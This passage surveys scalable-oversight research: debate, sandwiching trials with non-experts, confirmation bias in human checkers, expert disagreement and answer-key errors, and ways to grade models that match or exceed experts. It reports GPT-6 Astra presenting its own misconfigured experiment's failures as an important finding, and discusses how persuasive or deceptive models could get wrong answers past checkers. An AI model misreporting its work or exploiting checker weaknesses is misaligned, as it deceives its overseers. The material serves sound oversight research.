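The type of task partly explains these results. A debater can settle a question with one quotation when the judge can't see the text, but has to offer reasoning that the judge can follow and check when the judge sees everything. Programs suit this well because a critic can show that a program is wrong with a single input on which it fails. Mathematics with only a final answer suits it less well. In pilot debates, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense, so a critic could refute a step without showing that the answer was wrong.

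The judge's ability also matters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), judges with more general ability judged debates better. But judges who already know most of the answers, like the large models in the trial by Carro and colleagues, have little to gain from debate. Debate is most useful to a judge who can't find the answer but can follow an objection to it. Jiang's weakest judges apparently couldn't follow the objections.

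The baseline can make the same debate look like a success or a failure. The June update by Elasky and colleagues adds three sets of math problems, and its results include the judge's score when it sees only the answer. The scores are macro-F1 out of 100:

| Task | Debaters and judge | Answer alone | Answer and defense | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 72 | 77 | 90 | 91 |
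| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62 | 62 | 76 | 77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 66 | 69 | 85 | 83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 79 | 78 | 77 | 79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 73 | 74 | 75 | 74 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64 | 54 | 71 | 69 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75 | 68 | 73 | 75 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 63 | 54 | 63 | 58 |

Elasky and colleagues count debate as a success in five of eight pairings, because they compare it with consultancy, where the model defends its own answer. But in all three math pairings, the judge did worse after reading the model's defense than with the answer alone. For the gpt-oss models on math, debate beat consultancy by 6 points only because it avoided this harm, and the judge would have done just as well with the answer alone. Debate clearly helped in four of the eight pairings when compared with the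 answer alone. Someone choosing a method can usually show the judge only the answer with no extra effort, so debate should have to beat both that and consultancy.

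## Testing a checking method against expert answers

To test a checking method, researchers need claims that the checkers can't settle alone but whose answers someone else knows. In 2021, AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to arrange this, which she called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the checkers' and the experts'. The experts stay out of the checking and review the results afterward, so they can find wrong answers that the checkers felt sure were right.

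### Who does what

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into an experimental design with three parties:

- The non-experts understand the task and want to do it well, but lack some of the knowledge or skill it requires. They may use the model in any way they like. They may not get help from experts, including anything that experts have already written on the subject.
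- The model has most of the knowledge that the task requires, but doesn't reliably use it to give good answers.
- The experts can judge the work properly. They see it only when the non-experts have finished.

Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model has been trained on far more medical research than any one doctor has read, along with plenty of outdated studies and bad advice from the internet. The test is whether people with no medical training can get it to give only sound advice, without consulting a doctor or a medical book. For example, they might accept only the answers that the model gives consistently. Doctors would then assess the advice.

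In the full design, the non-experts keep working with the model until they are convinced that it performs well. The experts then compare it with a model they supervised themselves. If the non-experts' model does worse, the researchers improve the method and start again. The goal is a method that lets non-experts succeed on the first attempt, without any input from the experts. The non-experts must also be able to tell that they have succeeded, because nobody could confirm it for them when a model knows more than every expert.

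### The first trial

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version. Participants could chat with the model, an assistant built by Anthropic, but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Both tasks used questions with four options. One used exam questions from MMLU, and the other used questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes, while the model received the whole story.

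Each of the two tasks had five participants, but the results exclude one from each. Working alone, those two participants scored 84 and 89 percent, better than the model, so they didn't qualify as the non-experts the test required. Excluding them also made it harder to notice cases where the model's help is useless.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
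| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts or untimed readers (estimates) | 90% | 94% |

One person working with the model did better than either alone, and also beat the deference baseline, the 66 or 67 percent that someone would score by accepting the model's best answers.

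Participants learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation between questions to see whether the model would contradict itself. For the stories, they asked the model for quotations and searched the text for them.

They were much worse at knowing when they had succeeded. The four participants' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 exam questions and was wrong on 19 percent of them. The researchers had also told participants the correct answer after each question, which real overseers could not expect.

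### What the participants already knew

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data from this trial in *Confirmation bias*. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the difference was larger (3.6 and 5.8). If cross-examining the model had exposed its mistakes, one might expect longer conversations to end in right answers more often. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have followed a simpler strategy of answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model said.

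That strategy would be enough to explain the result. Someone who scores 57 percent on four-option questions by knowing some answers and guessing the rest must know about 43 out of 100. If they accept the model's answers to the other 57 questions, and the model gets its usual 57 percent of these right, that adds about 33 correct answers. Their total would be 76 percent, close to the 75 percent that the participants scored.

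The close match is partly luck. The model was probably weaker on questions that people found hard, and hard questions lead to longer conversations whatever strategy people use. But the calculation shows that people using the model can score higher than either would alone, without exposing any of its errors on questions they couldn't already answer. This explanation fits the reading task less well. The same calculation gives 72 percent for that task, below the actual 77, and conversation length made no clear difference. Participants in the reading task could check the model's quotations against the story.

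This kind of advantage shrinks as models improve. If the model were right 90 percent of the time, the same person would score 94 percent on the exam questions, 4 points better than the model instead of 18. If the model also knew everything the person knows, the advantage would disappear.

### Two less encouraging trials

For their own first study, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few people know: contract law, evidence law, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-option questions. Participants first answered alone, then spent about seven minutes per question talking to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. When asked directly, the model got exactly three of each person's four questions right. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and they received the tips from the earlier trial.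 Half of them also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation, much like a one-round debate.

Accuracy rose from 55 percent before the conversation to 71 percent afterward, still below the deference baseline of 75 percent. Accuracy afterward was 73 percent for people who had read both arguments and 69 percent for the others, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. On questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were right more often than the others. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

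The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, one per participant. Participants chose the right answer in 72 of them, or 38 percent, while random guessing would have given about half. They caught fewer errors than that, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. In 12 others, the participant had entered the wrong choice by mistake, used an outside source, already known the answer, or learned nothing useful. That leaves 40 cases, or 21 percent of the model's errors, in which participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. Looking for contradictions may not work on a more consistent model.

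The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. They saw an answer and argument from GPT-4, which was again right 75 percent of the time. Half of them also saw GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up. The freelancers scored 73 percent with the suggestions and 74 percent without. Experts thought that only about 40 percent of the suggestions were likely to help.

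After the research, participants were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor information that fits one's existing beliefs. Participants may have trusted the conclusion more each time they confirmed part of the argument, although an argument can contain many true statements and still reach a false conclusion. The pattern remained in a later group who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

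A checker can have this problem without seeing the model's answer, because guessing the answer may be enough. For example, someone asked to verify that a very capable model is safe may start by assuming that it is, because the model has been right about so much else.

Ten other people did the same research without any AI answers. They also averaged 73 percent, and two beat all 106 people who had seen the model's answers. The group was small and not part of the randomized comparison, but its results suggest that a checker could do the research before seeing the model's answer, accept the claims on which both agree, and leave the rest unresolved. Suppose the model is right 75 percent of the time, the checker's research is right 73 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They would agree on about 62 percent of the questions, and 89 percent of those shared answers would be right.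 But people and models often find the same questions hard, so the 89 percent is optimistic.

### How overall accuracy hides missed errors

Suppose a model answers 1,000 two-option questions and gets 750 right. The table compares four checkers, with the last row scaled up from the results of the 192-person study.

| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Overall accuracy | Share of accepted answers that are right |
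|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 750 of 750 | 0 of 250 | 75% | 75% |
| Rejects one in five at random | 600 | 50 | 65% | 75% |
| Often spots errors | 600 | 150 | 75% | 86% |
| People in the study | 616 | 94 | 71% | 80% |

The checker who accepts everything and the one who catches 60 percent of the errors both have an overall accuracy of 75 percent, so a trial that reported only that figure would not show the difference between them. If the model were right 99 percent of the time, a checker who accepted everything would be 99 percent accurate.

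The people in the study did worse overall than if they had accepted every answer, but their verdicts were still somewhat useful, since 80 percent of the answers they accepted were right. They also accepted more than 60 percent of the model's errors.

The same problem arises outside trials. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, notes that a record of approvals and rejections can't show whether the reviewer distinguished good work from bad.

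### Showing people evidence instead of verdicts

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues scored right and wrong advice separately in a series of trials at Google DeepMind. People recruited online and an AI fact-checker that could search the web each judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI was right about 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1 percent for people working alone. But on the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, people were right more often (71.3 percent, compared with 60.5). Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

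The researchers then tested different kinds of help on those 280 sentences. People who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86 percent of the time when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, so this help brought no clear overall gain. When people saw only search results and quotations from web pages, their accuracy rose from 71 to 79 percent where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong. Combining the votes of several people who had this second kind of help brought overall accuracy to 91.3 percent.

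In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people a model's two most likely answers helped them when the model was right but made no meaningful difference when it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered separate parts of the task without seeing the model's answers. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure of whether a model's justifications help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and finds that improving the justifications on this measure requires outside information suited to the subject.

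People don't always defer too much, though. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court issues when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. They worked with an AI assistant that was more accurate than they were. They caught most of its mistakes, and gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its errors. Checking a case against set requirements is probably easier than settling a point of contract law from scratch.

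Results like these can also go out of date. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of participants after more practice, the participants' accuracy without help had risen to 82.7 percent. Showing them evidence no longer helped, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

### Running a trial

These results suggest the following procedure:

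1. Choose questions with ground truth on which the model makes a fair number of mistakes. If it makes too few, plant some.
2. Ask participants for their own answer and their confidence before they see the model's. Report separately on the questions they couldn't answer.
3. Randomly assign participants to work alone, to see only the model's answer, or to use the method. Give every group the same time and sources.
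4. Calculate the deference baseline using the best way of questioning the model that you can find. In the trial by Bowman and colleagues, a better way raised it from 57 to 66 percent on the exam questions.
5. Report how many right answers and how many wrong answers participants accepted.
6. Keep the correct answers secret until the end, and ask participants which of their verdicts they would rely on.
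7. Repeat the trial with a wider gap in ability between the model and the participants.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with deliberately planted errors. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct assessments. Planting errors gives researchers enough wrong answers to study even when the model rarely makes mistakes, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

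Asking people to answer first can itself make them less likely to defer to the model. Every group should therefore answer first, and so should anyone who later uses the method in practice.

The questions have to get harder in the last step too. In an earlier experiment on debate, more capable judges did better, but the questions stayed equally difficult. Recchia and colleagues point out that those judges may simply have known more of the answers. A developer needs to know whether the false acceptance rate rises as the model gets further ahead of the checker.

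### Steering a software project

Researchers have also used the design to study how people instruct AI. A person who asks an AI agent to build a website may be unable to say exactly what they want, and later unable to tell whether they got it. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits the request into a tree of small decisions. For each decision, the user picks from a few options, ranks them, or answers "don't know" or "don't care". The system uses these replies to revise the remaining questions, then writes a requirements document.

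To test this, they wrote detailed requirements based on 37 real websites and gave the system only a one-line request for each. The score is the share of the original requirements that the finished document met:

| Model writing the document | No questions | Free conversation | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

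Zhou and colleagues report an improvement of up to 54 percent, which compares the last two results for Gemini. Gemini did better with no conversation than with a free one, so its improvement over the no-conversation score is smaller, at 19 percent. For Claude the gain is about 2 points.

In these tests, one language model played the non-expert and another served as judge in place of the expert. The simulated user had the full list of requirements, whereas a real client may not know everything they want. One real non-expert also tried the system on ten cases, and the documents improved as that person answered more questions. The trial therefore shows that small questions can draw out requirements from someone who has them in mind, but not that non-experts can tell whether the finished software is right.

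That second task may be much harder. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes a study by Wang and Wang (2026) in which people guided a coding agent by commenting only on the visible output. The agent did not fully succeed at any task. Many different faults in the code can produce the same visible output, so the agent could not identify the cause from the comments alone.

### How well a method should do

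Researchers disagree about what should count as success in these trials. Some look for a statistically significant gain over a baseline, while others want the checker to reach the right answer almost every time.

The trials at Google DeepMind are a good argument for the first standard. Raising accuracy from 87.7 to 91.3 percent removed 29 percent of the errors, and the researchers learned that people benefit more from evidence than from verdicts. A trial that required 99 percent accuracy would have counted this as a failure. No method in these trials comes close to that, so the requirement can't help anyone choose between existing methods.

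The case for the second standard begins with cost. Detecting a modest gain takes many cases, so each case has to be cheap, which usually means short questions and hired strangers who spend a few minutes on each. Trials like that are unlikely to run into the long, obfuscated arguments that defeated the human judges studied by Barnes and Christiano. A more demanding trial can use fewer cases, with trained judges who spend days on each one. If judges reject all of 59 randomly chosen wrong answers, we can be 95 percent confident that their false acceptance rate is below 5 percent. A comparison of two methods may need about 300 for each. (Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would also take about 300, without a single failure.)

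A gain over a baseline also gives little information about the errors that remain. At 91.3 percent accuracy, about one verdict in twelve is still wrong, and a model that trains on those verdicts can learn to make more of the errors the method misses.

The right standard depends on how the result will be used. A significant gain is a good reason to keep developing a method, but it isn't enough to justify relying on the method when a mistake would be serious. Bowman and colleagues made the same point about their own results. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production. The first company to do so would have little evidence other than trials, so those trials should meet the higher standard.

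### When the model knows more than the experts

Sandwiching stops working in its original form when the model outperforms every available expert, because nobody can mark the results. Researchers have a few substitutes for these cases.

Cotra suggested giving the same method to experts and non-experts. If the method makes up for missing knowledge, both groups should reach the same verdicts. For instance, ordinary people using the method with a stock-picking model should do as well as hedge fund analysts using it. But agreement could also mean that the model has fooled both groups, especially if they rely on the same AI assistant.

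She also suggests waiting to see what happens. A year later, anyone can look up which stocks rose. This works for predictions with a clear outcome, but it is slow. Some claims never get a clear outcome, and a hidden flaw in a program may have no effect for years.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* also shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from specialists who can only rule out wrong answers. Suppose each question has four options, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the model's answer is wrong, it has a one in three chance of being ruled out. So if specialists rule out the model's answer on 10 percent of the questions, about 30 percent of its answers are wrong. But specialists may find it easiest to rule out options that a strong model would never choose, which would make the estimated accuracy too high.

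The remaining option is to extrapolate. Cotra argued that if a method works in several subjects and for people of different abilities, there is no particular reason to expect it to fail when the model goes from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better. This is reasonable for a small step, provided the method doesn't depend on a weakness that the next model lacks. The people who caught GPT-3.5 contradicting itself relied on such a weakness, its inconsistency.

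### Whether weakened checkers are a fair test

In most of these trials, researchers create the gap in ability by limiting the checker's time, hiding a text, or recruiting people who have never studied the subject. These restrictions affect checkers differently. A reader given five minutes with a story still understands its sentences and will recognize a quotation that settles the question, but someone who doesn't know Lojban may look at the decisive rule without realizing it matters. People overseeing a model that uses concepts they have never learned would be more like the person who doesn't know Lojban, so trials with time limits or hidden texts probably make methods look better than they would be in that situation.

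Other features of the trials make methods look worse. Someone who spends an hour on an online study is a poor substitute for a professional overseer with months of training. The ten people in the second study who researched without AI scored from 50 to 90 percent, so selecting and training checkers might matter as much as the method.

The biggest difference may be that the wrong answers in both studies by Recchia and colleagues were accidental, and nobody had trained the model to defend them persuasively. The digit-sum test for multiplication catches most accidental errors but none of those designed to pass it, and a checking method could fail in the same way. A trial can reveal this only if it includes wrong answers from a model that is trying to get them accepted.

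## Relying on experts when models match or exceed them

Sandwiching works only if experts can grade the results. Once a model does about as well as the experts, some of the errors they attribute to it will be their own. This is much less of a problem for an expert who wrote the question around a result they already knew than for one who has to work out the answer.

### GPQA

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a test of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions so that a search engine would be little help. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the field got 34 percent right, although they could search the web and spent an average of more than half an hour per question. Other experts, who had a PhD in the field or were working toward one, got 65 percent. Each question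 has four options, so after allowing for lucky guesses, the outsiders knew about 12 percent of the answers and the experts about 53 percent. The experts' raw score rises from 65 to 74 percent if we discount clear mistakes that they recognized in retrospect.

Researchers mostly use a subset called GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions that two experts both answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. This filter removes many questions with a wrong answer key, because such a question stays in only if both experts made the same mistake as its author. But those two experts scored 100 percent on the subset by construction, so their score doesn't show how well other experts would do.

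GPT-4 scored 39 percent on GPQA when the test came out. In November 2025, Google reported that its Gemini 3 Pro model scored 91.9 percent on the test's Diamond questions. A test written by experts can show a model outperforming experts because a question's author may have spent months on the result behind it. The author knows the answer in the same way that someone who has multiplied two primes knows the factors of the product. But errors in the answer key still limit how accurately the test can measure a model.

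### Errors in the answer key

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collected solutions to difficult questions, some correct and some with errors that experts had located. Experts also marked which questions were unambiguous and ready to use. They approved 191 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, leaving out about 3.5 percent. In a set based on medical exam questions, they left out 97 of 319, or 30 percent. The researchers had selected those questions adversarially, which tends to pick out questions with bad answer keys because models that answer them correctly are marked wrong.

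Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviews whole benchmarks. Of eight benchmarks reported in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), it verified one, found three flawed, and could not judge four because they came with too little information.

A few mistakes in a test's answer key matter little while models are weak, but they matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 35 of 1,000 questions. A model that is right on 40 percent of the other 965 will get 579 of them wrong, so the bad questions account for at most 6 percent of its apparent errors. A model that is right on 95 percent will get only 48 wrong. If it also answers the 35 bad questions correctly, it will be marked wrong on them, and they will make up 42 percent of its apparent errors. A model that answered every question correctly would score 96.5 percent, less than a model that had memorized the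 key, mistakes included.

### How often experts agree

For many questions, the person who wrote the question doesn't know the answer, so researchers ask several experts and compare their judgments. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) did this in *NewsBench* for AI answers about politics and current events. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals helped write the standards, and specialists applied them independently. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

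| Question for the experts | Alpha |
|---|---|
| What type of source does the answer cite? | 0.83 |
| Is the answer politically neutral? | 0.72 |
| Does a state control the outlet it cites? | 0.69 |
| If the answer isn't neutral, which way does it lean? | 0.65 |
| Is this claim true? | 0.39 |

Experts probably agreed more about neutrality than about truth because they had a flowchart for neutrality, while they had to research the truth of each claim separately. Alpha can also make agreement look worse than it is. About one in five claims in the test was false, and two people who labeled claims at random in those proportions would disagree 32 percent of the time, so an alpha of 0.39 means the experts disagreed about 20 percent of the time.

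Wilde and colleagues also recorded the experts' reasons. Most disagreements were about how strictly to read a claim. For example, one claim was that most states openly say that the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two experts could know the same facts and still disagree about whether those facts justify "most". Senior experts settled such cases.

Experts were to label a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and true otherwise, even if it was ambiguous. A "true" label in this data can therefore mean either that the experts confirmed the claim or that they could neither confirm nor refute it.

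An AI judge that checked the same kind of claims appeared to reject too many true ones, so senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60 percent of these cases, either the judge was right or the claim was really ambiguous or had an identifiable problem with its evidence. For example, one claim was that all restrictions on Iran's missile program had expired, when some were still in force. Including the cases where the experts had agreed with the judge from the start, Wilde and colleagues conclude that about 85 percent of the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible.

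The second review is good evidence that the first labels were unreliable, but it doesn't show how often the experts were wrong, because the 60 percent also includes claims on which either verdict is reasonable. The review could also improve the judge's record but not worsen it, since the fact-checkers looked only at cases where the experts had overruled the judge, not those where the two had agreed and might both have been wrong.

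In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues measured how well experts' verdicts on solutions in medicine and law matched the labels other experts had already given them. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a checker accepts most of the sound work and most of what they accept is sound. The middle column shows the F1 of someone who accepts everything, calculated from the number of sound and flawed items.

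| Material | Experts' F1 | F1 from accepting everything | Flaws described in the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard medical exam questions (one clinician) | 0.55 | 0.44 | 34% |
| Single sentences about surgery (majority of three clinicians) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 85% |
| Single sentences about contract and evidence law | 0.91 | 0.69 | 59% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.89 | 0.50 | 60% |

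On the hard medical questions, the clinician did only a little better than someone who accepted every solution. The researchers had selected the questions adversarially, and the labels drew on the views of several clinicians, so this result doesn't represent everyday medicine. But a company that hired one doctor to mark a strong model's answers to questions like these would learn very little about the model. In law, experts mostly agreed on which sentences were flawed but often disagreed about what was wrong with them. A Claude model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same flaw, so some of the apparent disagreements may be its mistakes.

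### Marking against a professional standard

Experts who disagree about details may still recognize unacceptable work. Epoch AI relies on this when it tests whether models could do its staff's jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks from its everyday work, such as designing a graphic or drafting a short research article. Staff graded the results by hand against a list of what they would expect from an employee. A score of 100 percent would mean a model could take over the task.

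*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest in a hand-marked test in October 2026, with an average of 65 percent. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. Hong repeated the test in November with newer models, and again none met the standard (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points less than Fable 5.2, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Marking by hand can therefore reveal differences that benchmarks miss.

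Expert review can also catch mistakes that nobody thought to look for. In a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A colleague who reads the write-up can see that the conclusion doesn't follow, whereas an answer key could hardly have caught the mistake, because a research experiment has no single right result.

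This approach can't register work better than the standard. The scale ends at 100 percent, so a model that did the job better than anyone at Epoch would score the same as one that was just good enough. It might even score lower if staff mistook an unfamiliar method for an error. Once Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable basic chart most of the time, Epoch dropped that task from the test and partly automated it. This makes sense for deciding what to automate, but the test stops measuring a skill at the point where a model might start to overtake people.

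The grades also depend on the graders. Epoch AI's *how close is ai to taking my job*, which describes a forerunner of the test, calls this kind of evaluation subjective. Having models do the grading wouldn't solve the problem, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

### Marking against what turned out to be true

Medicine sometimes allows a different kind of test, because a later examination or the course of the disease can show what was wrong with the patient. Microsoft used this kind of test in a study published in *Science* in October 2026. An earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describes how the researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises. A physician or a model starts with a short summary of the case and has to ask a separate model for any other finding. The score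 depends on whether the final diagnosis is right, and the researchers also add up the cost of the visits and tests.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one model play five doctors, including one whose job is to argue against the leading diagnosis. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a case from the study in which a patient had repeated falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5, used alone, requested a series of tests for nerve disorders and never found the cause. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to an earlier stomach operation and a diet with little fruit, and requested a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

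Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right in 83 percent of the journal cases, while physicians who could use reference materials were right in 36 percent. 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that physicians without reference materials were right 22 percent of the time. On a separate set of emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians scored 47 percent.

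The study could show that the system outperformed physicians because the physicians didn't decide which answers were right. If each model had instead been scored by how often it agreed with a physician who had reference materials, a model that was always right would have scored 36 percent. It could have scored higher only by copying the physicians' mistakes.

Checking answers against a known diagnosis still tests only part of medical work. The physicians in the study were generalists, and 박 reports an objection by the news site TechCrunch that hospitals give such cases to specialists or teams. So the results don't show that the system beats the best available experts. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better. A system can also reach the right diagnosis through faulty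 reasoning, or follow it with bad advice about treatment. Published cases are a further problem because a model may have read them in training.

Using records from real patients avoids some of this. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes another study in *Science*, by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. They gave an OpenAI model past cases from the hospital's emergency department and graded its diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors. Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will use Microsoft's system directly.

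A checker who can mark a model's work against both recorded outcomes and staff judgment should use both. If a model scores well on outcomes but staff keep rejecting its work, it may be reaching right answers in ways that nobody could safely act on, or doing something the staff don't yet understand. However, most professional work, such as making a chart, has no recorded outcome to show which of two versions was better.

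### Asking each expert for less

Specialists who can't answer a whole question can still rule out wrong options, which is enough to estimate a model's accuracy. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* gives the example of a cardiologist who can't name a patient's disease but can say that the heart isn't the cause.

Suppose a model has diagnosed 400 patients, choosing each time between a heart problem, a lung problem, a stomach problem and an anxiety disorder. To check it:

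1. Send each case to one of four specialists at random, and ask only whether the problem is in their field.
2. In about 100 cases the specialist says yes. These have a known diagnosis, so compare it with the model's in the usual way.
3. In about 300 cases the specialist says no. Count how often the model chose the diagnosis that the specialist ruled out. Say this happens 15 times, or in 5 percent of these cases.
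4. Because cases go to specialists at random, only about a third of the model's errors show up. Multiply 5 percent by 3 to get an error rate of 15 percent, or an accuracy of 85 percent.

Each specialist judges about 100 cases and never has to make a full diagnosis. Sending cases at random also prevents specialists from choosing the easiest option to rule out. But with 300 such answers, the estimate of 85 percent is accurate only to within about 7 points, compared with 4 points for 300 full diagnoses. Matching the precision of full diagnoses takes about 3.4 times as many cases.

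The method still requires good experts. Suppose each specialist overlooks one in ten of the patients who have a problem in their field. The model is right in most of those ten or so cases, but its answer counts as ruled out, and multiplying by three magnifies the error. The estimated accuracy in step 4 falls from 85 to about 77 percent. The method also assumes that every patient has exactly one of the four problems, and it measures only how often the model is right overall. If the cardiologist rules out a heart problem and the model had diagnosed a lung problem, we still don't know whether the model is right about that patient.

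*FindTheFlaws* saves experts' time in another way. For the GPQA Diamond questions, experts wrote a correct solution and a flawed one, so they knew where the error was without searching for it. Researchers can use the pair to test any number of checkers. Each checker decides whether a solution is sound and describes any error it finds, and the researchers compare that description with the expert's.

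On these questions, the model that best told sound solutions from flawed ones had an F1 of 0.80. The model that best described errors matched the expert's account of the first error in 69 percent of the flawed solutions. Recchia and colleagues also showed OpenAI's o3 the sound and flawed solutions side by side and asked it what went wrong in the flawed one. Even then, it matched the expert only 79 percent of the time, so 100 percent isn't a realistic target. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

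A test that asks for the error itself is harder to pass by luck or by noticing the style of a bad solution. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at recognizing that a GPQA solution was flawed, but worse at explaining why. The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. Experts described the same problem as the original annotators in only 26 percent of these arguments, and the best model did so in 40 percent.

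In the hard medical solutions, the best model correctly described 80 percent of the flaws, while the clinician correctly described 34 percent. So errors that several experts have carefully located can be used to test a checker that is better than any one of them. But experts can plant or locate only errors they understand, and Recchia and colleagues point out that the errors of a deceptive model may be of a different kind.

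### When an expert and a model disagree

A vote among experts is a poor way to settle a disagreement with a strong model. Suppose three experts answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 65 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right 72 percent of the time. Suppose also that a model is right 92 percent of the time and its errors are independent of the experts' errors. When the model and the majority disagree, the model is right in 82 percent of cases. Siding with the experts would usually be a mistake, but overseers who always deferred to the model would no longer be checking it.

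A better approach is to find out what caused the disagreement:

1. Look for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Somebody might run the program, order the blood test or, in mathematics, ask for a machine-checked proof.
2. If there is none, have new experts answer the question before they see either answer. Ask them whether more than one answer is defensible.
3. Show them both answers with the reasons for each, without revealing which one came from the model. Ask for the specific step or fact that is wrong.
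4. Take the objection back to the original expert and see whether they accept it, as GPQA's experts did when they recognized their own mistakes.
5. Replace vague words with precise ones and ask again.

Reviewers can then sort the disagreement as follows:

| What the reviewers find | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Evidence or a specific objection refutes the model's answer | Model error |
| Evidence or a specific objection refutes the expert's answer, and the expert accepts it | Expert error |
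| New experts split, and agree once the wording is precise | Ambiguous question |
| Experts reject the model's answer but can't say what is wrong with it | Unresolved |

The experts misjudged the claim about Iran's missile program, because one restriction still in force is enough to refute "all restrictions". The claim about the Security Council was ambiguous. If it had said that at least 97 of the 193 member states had publicly criticized the Council's legitimacy, the experts could have looked for the statements and counted them instead of arguing about the word "most", though they might still not have found enough evidence either way.

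The last row of the table is easy to misuse. A benchmark normally counts such a case as a model error, which is reasonable while experts are clearly better than the model. Once they no longer are, in some of these cases the model will have noticed something the experts were never taught, and in others it will have given a wrong answer with a flaw that is hard to find.

In step 3, a persuasive model could talk experts out of a right answer. Reviewers can estimate how often this happens by mixing in questions with known answers and giving the experts convincing arguments for wrong answers to them.

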